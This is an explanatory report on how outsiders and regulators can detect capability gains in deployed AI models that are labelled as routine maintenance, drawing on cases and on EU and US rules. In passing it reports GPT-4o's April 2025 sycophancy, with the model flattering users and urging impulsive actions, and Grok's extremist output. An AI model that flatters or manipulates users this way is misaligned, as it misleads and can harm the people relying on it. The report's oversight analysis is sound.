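# Detecting Capability-Enhancing Updates to Deployed AI Models Labelled as Maintenance

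## Deployed models and the ways they are updated

Companies that offer AI models to the public keep changing them after release. Some changes fix faults, and others give the model new abilities. The developer decides how to describe each change. A maintenance label is a description, such as "bug fix", "patch" or "routine improvement", which implies that nobody needs to reassess the model. A capability-enhancing update is a change after which the system, when properly tested, can do materially more than it could at a fixed baseline. An update can have a maintenance label and still be capability-enhancing, so users, researchers, auditors, regulators and other governments need a way to detect such updates.

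Detecting capability-enhancing updates matters mainly because of safety testing. Before a major release, developers and sometimes outside institutes check whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and the results influence which safeguards accompany it. Those results describe the version of the model that was tested.

Models can improve a good deal between major launches. The Future Society, in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, analysed 143 changelogs (published notes of changes) from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. Updated models scored on average 10.2% higher than their first releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning. The organisation also judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, roughly the risk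 of large-scale harm, while 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. The 61.1% figure is loose because the category includes new features and wider distribution as well as stronger models. The benchmark gains are firmer, though the models are long out of date. The developers had announced all of these changes, so none of the figures measures how often updates are mislabelled.

### Weights, snapshots and aliases

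A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Given some text, the weights determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The main training run sets the weights, and post-training adjusts them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual post-training procedure, in which developers fine-tune the model on good answers written by people or existing models, then apply reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

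Some developers publish their models' weights, and a downloaded copy stays the same until whoever holds it changes it. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers, and customers use the model through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to the model and receive its output. The developer can then replace the weights between one request and the next.

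A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as GPT-4-0613. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to a new snapshot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of deepseek-chat, a name that has worked continuously since May 2024 while the model behind it has advanced through several versions. Customers who wrote that name into their software received newer models without changing their code. DeepSeek disclosed this in its changelog, noting that it had kept the old name for compatibility while upgrading the model. Anthropic and Google also tell customers that their aliases can move to new snapshots. But of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored on disclosure, only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

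Requesting a snapshot by its exact identifier does not guarantee an unchanged system, because the provider can change much of what surrounds the weights without changing the identifier.

### The layers of a deployed system

Abraham and Bucknall distinguish a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer. Changes at the model layer alter the weights. They include further post-training and two ways of making a model cheaper to run: quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, and distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Both methods change the model's outputs and usually make it slightly less capable.

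The system layer is what the provider puts around the weights. It includes:

- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's words;
- classifiers, which are filters that screen requests and answers;
- document retrieval and tools such as web search;
- routing rules that determine which of several models takes a request;
- the budget of computation that the model may spend on reasoning before it answers;
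- the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens.

Changing the safeguards around a model can matter as much as new training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes two products with the same weights. Mythos is available to a small number of vetted partners and Fable to the public. Fable's classifiers block requests in areas such as hacking and biology or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On tests of skills such as writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws), Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%, with safeguards triggered on 20.9% of Fable's trials. If Anthropic switched off the cyber classifiers, every Fable user would gain Mythos's hacking ability without any change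 to the weights.

At the surface layer, the same model behaves differently in Anthropic's own apps and in the API. When a classifier triggers in the apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app shows a notice saying so. The API by default blocks the request and returns a reason, though developers can arrange for another model to answer. An auditor who tests only through the API is therefore testing a slightly different product from the app.

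Governance rules attach mostly to the model layer, as Abraham and Bucknall observe, although many of the changes happen in the other two.

### What outsiders can see

Ordinary users have a chat window and whatever release notes the company publishes. Developers who build products on a model can also request a particular version, where the provider offers one, and send it the same questions every day. Researchers and auditors mostly work with the same tools. These groups all have black-box access, which means they see only inputs and outputs. White-box access, to the weights and the internal computation, is normally limited to the company. A few outside evaluators get special arrangements before a launch. Anthropic, for example, lets some of them test versions of a model with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Regulators can demand documents where a law entitles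 them to, but a foreign government can do so only if an agreement grants it that right.

Much of the system is hidden even from a careful tester. Abraham and Bucknall could not inspect the system prompts used in production, and none of the nine providers in their sample disclosed in its API responses which route a request had taken. Six providers' terms of service restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses, which may discourage independent evaluation.

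Even a fully announced update can be hard to understand. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley coined the term update opacity for cases where experts cannot say why a model now gives a different output for the same input than its previous version did. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) trace the problem to several sources. There may be no usable records, or the user may be unable to reach them in time, or they may be too technical or too abstract to help. A clinician may have access to the update notes but no time to read them during acute care. Ferrario and Hatherley do not want developers to announce every change, because too many trivial notices would overload the people who have to read them. The developer who wrote the update must therefore decide, at least initially, which changes matter.

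### Four questions about an update

People who suspect a hidden upgrade often conflate several questions: whether the system changed, whether its capability rose, whether the developer had a duty to notify anyone, and whether the model now in service is the one that evaluators tested.

Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. Quantization changes a model's outputs without adding capability. A real capability gain may be too small for any rule to require a report. A model that hasn't changed since deployment may still differ from the one that evaluators tested. For some of its chemical and biological tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot with the refusal training removed. It did not directly compare that snapshot's performance with the final model's, though it expected the relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation may well be right, but outsiders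 have to take it on trust. A chain of custody would let them check the link between the evaluated model and the served one.

Disclosure can fail in two ways. A silent update affects behaviour without a public notice that ties it to a named version and date. A mislabelled update comes with a notice that misdescribes what the update does. Statistical monitoring of outputs can expose a silent update, but it helps much less with a mislabelled one, because everybody already knows that something changed and the dispute is over what changed.

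### GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Fable 5

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed this to the combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

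OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. It later conceded that its release notes had lacked detail, and promised to announce even subtle updates in future. Nothing in the episode suggests deceit. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI went ahead although some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and its launch process had no specific test for sycophancy. Even a label given in good faith depends on the developer's tests, so an update could add a capability that nobody had tested for and still be labelled as maintenance.

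In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt on 14 May, which it said had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (IT-Online). The company admitted that someone had bypassed its code review for prompts (IT-Online; Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). By its own account, xAI had been serving a change that its review process never approved, and a company in that position cannot label an update correctly even if it wants to.

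xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In July Grok produced antisemitic output, which xAI attributed to an update on 7 July to code upstream of the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company's explanation quoted an instruction that, as the software developer Simon Willison noticed, was missing from the published history of prompts. He put the gap down to a manual process for posting them. What outsiders had was a record of what xAI posted, which need not match what it served.

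When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the system card disclosed that the company would deliberately weaken the model's help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, and that users would not see this happening. The original wording, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed the methods as modifying the prompt, applying steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs), or fine-tuning a small set of parameters. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The statement is on page 13 of the system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, gives the card's length as 319 pages.

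Researchers objected at once, some because hidden limits would prevent academics from benchmarking the model. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It recorded the change in a dated changelog at the front of the system card. It also replaced the original description in the same revision, so the current edition describes the first version only briefly.

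Anthropic published the policy on launch day, together with the model, but users had no sign in a given conversation that the limits were active. Whether the limits were "undisclosed" therefore depends on what one expects disclosure to cover. For anyone measuring capability, the missing sign is a serious omission. A low score on AI-development tasks might have reflected the limits rather than the model's ability, and lifting them later would have looked like a jump in ability even without new training.

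None of these incidents involved a developer deliberately passing off a capability gain as maintenance, and no such case has been confirmed. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Developers usually have commercial reasons to advertise improvements, so they are unlikely to conceal them. But they have a reason to conceal a gain when admitting it would trigger a new assessment, cause a delay or put them in breach of an agreement. In those cases, an outsider with black-box access would struggle to prove anything.

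### Models that learn while in use

All of this assumes that the weights do not change between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the current routine as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Continual learning removes the freeze, so the weights keep changing in response to live use. This differs from a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, which is text the model looks up while its weights stay the same.

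The essay's example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety evaluation and then spends six months learning from its users, some of whom are security researchers with legitimate reasons to discuss vulnerabilities. The assistant gets better at exploiting software, although nobody intended it to and no engineer shipped an upgrade. It may also come to refuse less often, because users who push back on a refusal usually have a good reason. No specific version or date marks these changes, and declaring a new version after one million interactions, or after ten million, would be arbitrary.

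The Initiative wrote that, as of 7 January 2026, continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. The responses it lists include logs of what a model has learned and a limit on how far the model may drift from its evaluated state before it is automatically re-evaluated. It considers none of these responses fully developed. A drift limit would also need a measure of distance that tracks capability, which counting changed weights or answers does not provide.

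## What makes an update capability-enhancing

Two testers who examine the same update should reach the same verdict on it, and for that they need a shared definition of capability. A workable one is the best performance that a system reaches on a family of tasks, under stated tools, budget and elicitation. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a system can do. In symbols:

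C(S) = max over e in E of P(S, e; F, T, B)

An update that turns a baseline system S₀ into a new system S₁ is capability-enhancing if

C(S₁) − C(S₀) > m

The terms have these meanings:

- S is the whole deployed system, meaning the weights and whatever the provider puts around them.
- F is the family of tasks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI testing institute, has separate families for hacking, for autonomy (including simplified self-replication) and for writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. A system can gain on one family and stand still on the others.
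- T is the set of tools that the tester may attach. Tools that the provider builds in belong to S.
- B is the budget for each task, in computation or in number of attempts.
- E is the set of methods that the tester may try, such as different prompts or scaffolds. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. P is the average score that the system gets with method e, and taking the maximum means that a clumsy prompt doesn't count against the system.
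- S₀ is the version that went through the last full assessment.
- m is the margin, the smallest gain that counts.

No single margin suits every family. Five points on a school mathematics test may mean little, while a smaller gain could matter a great deal for a model just short of being able to help with a biological weapon. Developers have already had trouble telling whether their models can give such help. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra safeguards because it could not rule this out.

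A margin also has to be measured on a test where scores can still rise. If two versions both score close to 100%, the difference between their scores is close to zero, however much capability the second has gained. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it was less confident than before in its risk assessment of an unreleased model, "Model 2". Its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered increases in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

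The old and new versions must be tested with the same elicitation methods, because these methods improve and an unchanged model can score higher today than it did at release. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds for a fixed target model. On one of the two platforms, scaffolds that the target built for itself raised its score by 0.17, and scaffolds from stronger builders raised it by 0.31. Different scaffolds also fixed partly different sets of errors, so the best score from any one of them is a lower bound on what the model can do. A tester who ran the old version with last year's prompts and the new version with this year's scaffold would attribute some of the scaffold's effect to the update.

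### Willingness, reliability, cost and speed

A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. Developers can tell refusal from inability by testing a version without refusal training or filters, as Anthropic does in some of its evaluations. An outsider can only try to persuade the model to comply, and will usually underestimate its capability in the areas where it refuses.

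A model's superficial habits, such as how it formats code, can also mislead a tester. tairc's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* describes a comparison by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of the later code at first looked less executable, but it did better once the researchers corrected its formatting. A test that didn't correct the formatting would have recorded this change in behaviour as a loss of skill.

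Reliability is harder to separate from capability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model more reliable at things it could already do from training that expands what it can do. A higher score after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could come from either. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that when an update keeps a model close to its starting point, training mainly changes how likely the model is to produce behaviours it already had.

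How much a higher single-attempt success rate matters depends on the number of attempts allowed and whether answers can be checked. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in one attempt out of ten, and the tester allows twenty independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer automatically. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Training that lifts the single-attempt rate to nine in ten raises that chance by only 12 percentage points. If nobody can check the answers, the user has to rely on a single attempt, and the same training adds 80 points.

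A modest gain in reliability can be a large gain in capability for agents that work through long sequences of actions. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a fifty-step task without an error about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so about 60% of the time.

A price cut lets a customer buy more attempts, and a faster model gets more done before a deadline. Both let the customer use more computation within the same budget of money or time, but neither changes what the system achieves with a given amount of computation.

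### Gains without new weights

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Each score used a different harness, which is the scaffold in which a benchmark runs a model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

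The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. It gives the model all the information needed to solve a game, but leaves it to the model to choose what to write in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

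OpenAI had worked out why this matters two months earlier, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

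The two headline scores for Astra come from different reasoning settings, "max" for the Standard harness and "high" for the adapter. When both are set to "high", the gap is wider, with 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result. Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch story had made that comparison without a caveat.

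Astra did not become more capable between the two runs. A tester who can choose the harness takes the higher score, so 62.7% underestimates Astra's capability for anyone able to use OpenAI's settings. But a provider might offer a product that discards reasoning between steps, with no way for customers to change that. If the provider switched them to the second arrangement, the product could gain 37 points on tasks like these without any new training. The provider could truthfully call the change a fix to how the product stores conversation history.

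OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, already use both settings, so turning them on could not produce a similar gain there. ARC-AGI-3 is also unusually sensitive to memory, and the same settings would probably add much less to tasks that a model answers in one go. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The higher score is a vendor's claim about its own product and deserves less weight than ARC Prize's runs.

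*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (December 2023) made the general point in its title, but developers' safety policies were slow to take it up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for its treatment of post-training enhancements. The developer had promised to allow for uncertainty about them but hadn't said how much. The framework got 0% for evaluation frequency because it did not tie the timing of evaluations to growth in effective computing power. The review also noted that gains from post-training enhancements scale more easily with reasoning models, since an operator can often increase capability by using more computation when running the model.

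### Six hard cases

An agent acts by writing tool calls, structured commands that software called a parser must read. If the parser is faulty, the agent fails at tasks that the model can do. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K2, saw significant differences in tool-call performance between the companies that host the model, and created the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to monitor them. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce Moonshot's near-perfect results on vLLM, a program for serving models. The engineer advised users to use copies of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the files that format a conversation for the model.

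A host that repairs a parser fault of this kind can accurately call the update a "bug fix", even if its agents then succeed far more often. The update is capability-enhancing if the evaluators used the faulty parser, because the system can now do things that nobody has assessed. It is not if they used a working parser, because the repair only brings the served system back to the level they assessed. It also isn't capability-enhancing if users could already see the raw output and parse it themselves, because a competent tester would have done that at the baseline.

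Whether reversing a lossy compression enhances capability also depends on which version was evaluated. If a provider evaluates a model at full precision, serves a quantized copy to save money and later restores full precision, it adds nothing to the assessed baseline, but if it submitted the quantized copy for evaluation, serving the original releases a stronger system than the one evaluators saw. Outsiders will often struggle to distinguish these cases. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published the precision at which it serves each model. Short benchmarks can also hide the damage that quantization does, so Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recommends checking hosts with long mathematics problems.

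A provider can raise the default reasoning budget or its ceiling. Users who could already select maximum effort gain no capability when it becomes the default, though many of them will notice better answers. A higher ceiling counts as capability-enhancing if the gain exceeds the margin and users could not have matched it with repeated attempts inside the budget B. The gain can be large, as in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. But more effort doesn't always raise the score or the cost. Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to "none", twice its result at "low", and the run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six. A tester therefore has to try every setting rather than assume that the most expensive one is the strongest.

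Adding a web tool enhances capability for people who use the chat application and can't attach their own tools, if their tasks benefit from searching. It usually doesn't for API customers, because they could already connect a search engine. When the gain differs between the chat application and the API, it makes sense to judge the update by the larger gain. A code tool can add even more capability. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs during the games, the model built its own parsers, planners and search algorithms, and ARC Prize treated the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

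Fewer refusals widen access to what the model could already do. This is not a capability gain, because a proper baseline test already measures what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. For an attacker, the effect may be much the same as a capability gain, so a developer should report a loosened safeguard, but as a change to safeguards. If the baseline test didn't get past the refusals, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from fewer refusals or greater capability.

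Finally, cheaper serving lets a provider run more copies at the same cost. If B is an amount of money, every price cut is potentially a capability-enhancing update, which would overwhelm any notification system. Stating B as an amount of computation avoids this, because cheaper serving then does not count. An update that lets a system do the same work with fewer tokens still counts if the system can then achieve more within the limit. However, some harms depend on volume. Ten thousand copies searching for software flaws will find more than ten would, and a per-task limit does not capture this difference, so regulators would need to track the scale of deployment separately.

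### False, mistaken and disputed labels

A maintenance label on a capability-enhancing update is false if the developer knew of the gain and hid it, and mistaken if the developer sincerely believed that nothing important had changed, for example because the engineers who repaired a parser never reran the hacking tests. The model's outputs are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence of what the developer knew, which is found in internal test results and messages.

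Many disagreements about whether an update enhances capabilities will be about words. On 28 May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek posted a new version of its R1 reasoning model, R1-0528, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Jiang (2025), in *DeepSeek quietly updates R1 AI model amid anticipation for next-gen tech*, reported that the company posted it without documentation and called it a "minor update". Caixin called the upgrade major in the headline of *DeepSeek Unveils Major Upgrade to Match Rivals Like ChatGPT* (2025), which reported that a formal announcement followed later that day. In its model card, DeepSeek called the update a "minor version upgrade" but also wrote that it had "significantly improved" the model's reasoning.

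The gains in DeepSeek's reasoning model came from more computation and better algorithms in post-training. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Upgrades AI Reasoning Model to Rival OpenAI and Google* reported that accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics test rose from 70% to 87.5%, and the average number of tokens per question from 12,000 to 23,000. VentureBeat also reported a rise from 63.5% to 73.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

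R1-0528 was capability-enhancing by most reasonable margins, and an assessor should have treated it that way. It would still be unfair to call the "minor" label false, because DeepSeek published the gains itself and may have meant only that the model kept its name. The size of the gain is also open to dispute, since a tester who limited both versions to 12,000 tokens per question would probably have found a smaller improvement than one who set no limit.

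### The contents of ordinary changelogs

The Future Society's study of 143 changelogs gives a rough picture of what developers put into updates. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* describes how the organisation sorted the updates into eight types. They include:

- expanded capabilities, such as longer outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet;
- new features, such as web search in Mistral's Le Chat;
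- extension to new platforms, such as the Gemini app on iPhones;
- minor performance improvements;
- changes to developer tools;
- safety improvements.

The organisation then matched each type to the sources of systemic risk listed in the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice. Its figure of 61.1% for updates that could raise systemic risk therefore comes from its own classification of developers' announcements, not from testing the individual updates for risk. Neither that figure nor the 4.8% for safety updates corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the percentages must be based on a different count, perhaps because one changelog can contain several updates.

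The study's benchmark gains compare updated models with their first releases, so they measure the combined effect of a series of updates. The article doesn't make clear whether the gains are percentage points or relative increases.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Comparing updated models with their first releases is also the right choice for oversight. A rule that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a large gain made through small updates. If the margin is five points and every update adds four, no update exceeds the margin, but after ten updates the model scores forty points above the version that evaluators tested. A developer could avoid reassessment deliberately by splitting one large upgrade into several parts, or unintentionally by making small improvements every month.

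Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. OpenAI's releases in Epoch's table of frontier models show how the two rules differ.

| Release | Date | Index | Gain over the release above | Gain over GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 4.78 | 5.07 |
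| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 6.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 8.55 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 11.71 |

With a five-point margin, the moving baseline never triggers a reassessment, although the index rises by almost twelve points in under nine months. With GPT-5 as a fixed baseline, GPT-5.2 Pro triggers one. If that model then became the new baseline, GPT-5.5 Pro would trigger another. These were openly announced products, not updates labelled as maintenance, and some came from different lines. The five-point margin is only an illustration, and Epoch's uncertainty ranges span several points, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 Pro really crosses it. Testers need statistics to establish a gain of that size.

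A moving baseline can also cause false alarms. If a provider temporarily compresses a model that evaluators have already assessed and then restores it, the restored version outperforms the compressed one and triggers a review.

When customers call a model by its alias, their baseline for comparison can change without their choosing it. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases of DeepSeek's deepseek-chat in nineteen months. Anyone who compared its answers only with those from the month before would have missed most of the cumulative change.

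A fixed baseline requires somebody to keep the old version running so that testers can try new elicitation methods on it, but providers retire old models. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until September. The baseline also has to move eventually, or every new release would trigger a review. It should move only after a full assessment has covered the newer version. Otherwise, the developer could reset it just by shipping an update.

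*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed repeating a light risk assessment of deployed models at regular intervals, for example every three months, as well as before large updates. Regular checks catch an accumulation of small changes that no single update would reveal, and they don't depend on anyone deciding which updates are "large". But each check has to compare the model with the version that last had a full assessment. If it used the previous quarter's version instead, the baseline would still move, and a developer could pass every check while its model improved steadily.

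## Duties to notify and who classifies the update

Regular checks of a released model happen only if somebody has a duty to run them. The European Union, California and New York have each created duties for developers who change a released frontier model. The rules use words such as "materially" and "substantially" without setting a numerical threshold, so the developer is the first to decide whether an update is large enough to trigger these duties.

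### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for models to those with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that condition. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and keep its technical documentation up to date. The Act doesn't state how large a later change has to be before the provider must evaluate the model again.

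The Code of Practice is more specific. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The rules on updates are in the part on systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code writes a Model Report. The report explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code's examples of such grounds are:

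- one of the conditions that the developer listed has come about;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for example because of further post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use;
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
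- better testing methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

Because the list includes tools and computation, the rule can apply even when the weights have not changed. If a provider began preserving a model's reasoning between steps, and its agents improved as much as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, the provider would probably have to update the report. But the Code does not define "material", so two honest providers could disagree about whether a change is material.

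When the developer makes a deliberate change that undermines the justification, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It may reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply. For most risks and testing methods, the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluation, so a material update could be delayed by about four weeks. If the developer learns of the grounds only after release, it has "a reasonable amount of time".

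The developer must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, access to the new report within five business days after the update is "confirmed", which the Code's glossary defines as the report having received the developer's own internal approvals. The AI Office may therefore receive the report when the public already has the update. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 business days, provided it sends an interim report first.

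Developers must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has undermined the justification. They can skip the report if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already passed.

### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

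To use this exemption for a given systemic risk, the developer compares its model with a safe reference model. It must not foresee the new model causing the harm in a materially different way. On light benchmarks of general and risk-relevant capabilities, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no other difference between the models that could materially raise the risk. It may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.

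If a model qualifies for the exemption, its developer does not have to appoint independent evaluators or publish a summary of its Model Report, and the six-monthly updates stop.

The choice of reference model largely solves the problem of the moving baseline. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report. If a developer adds four points with each of ten updates and none of them is fully assessed, it has to compare the tenth version with the last fully assessed model rather than with the ninth version, and the comparison shows the forty-point gain. However, models released before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment under the Code if the developer has no other reason to consider their risks unacceptable.

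The comparison is only as good as the benchmarks, and the developer runs those itself.

### The one-third-of-compute guideline

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original required 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

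This rule applies to downstream modifiers. It does not let the original developer skip reassessment when an update uses less than a third of the original computation. The same guidelines treat the original developer's later training as part of the same model's life cycle, and the duty to manage systemic risk continues throughout.

Abraham and Bucknall object that the threshold mainly addresses fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the deployed system, such as new tools or routing rules. The threshold would also measure capability poorly if the Commission extended it to original developers, because a better scaffold can increase capability without any training computation.

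Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so a developer that departs from the Code can still argue that it met its legal duties in another way.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA's database copy of the law, 2025).

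The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. Each large developer therefore sets its own threshold, but failing to comply with its own framework is a violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they don't have to explain how they decide when one is due.

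The transparency report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large developers also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far third parties were involved. None of these items requires the developer to explain what changed since the previous version, but the EU Code requires a changelog in each updated Model Report.

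The rule clearly applies when the original developer modifies its own model, but the newsletter post *More on SB 53* raises the question of whether it also applies when somebody else does. It is also unclear whether a new system prompt or scaffold makes a "modified version" of a model. The rule's text mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when explaining how to count training computation, but has no comparable language about tools.

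A model can come under the law after release because the computation total includes both the original training run and any later training by the developer. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train is below the threshold, but it becomes a frontier model if reinforcement learning adds another 2 × 10²⁵.

During the bill's passage, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers it covers. They replaced it with annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York kept more flexibility. The RAISE Act uses the same definitions and wording about substantially modified models, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. But it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the Act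 and consider additional reporting requirements. That office could specify, without a new law, which updates must be reported.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement listing the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and to renew it after a "material change" in those details. This requirement does not cover model updates.

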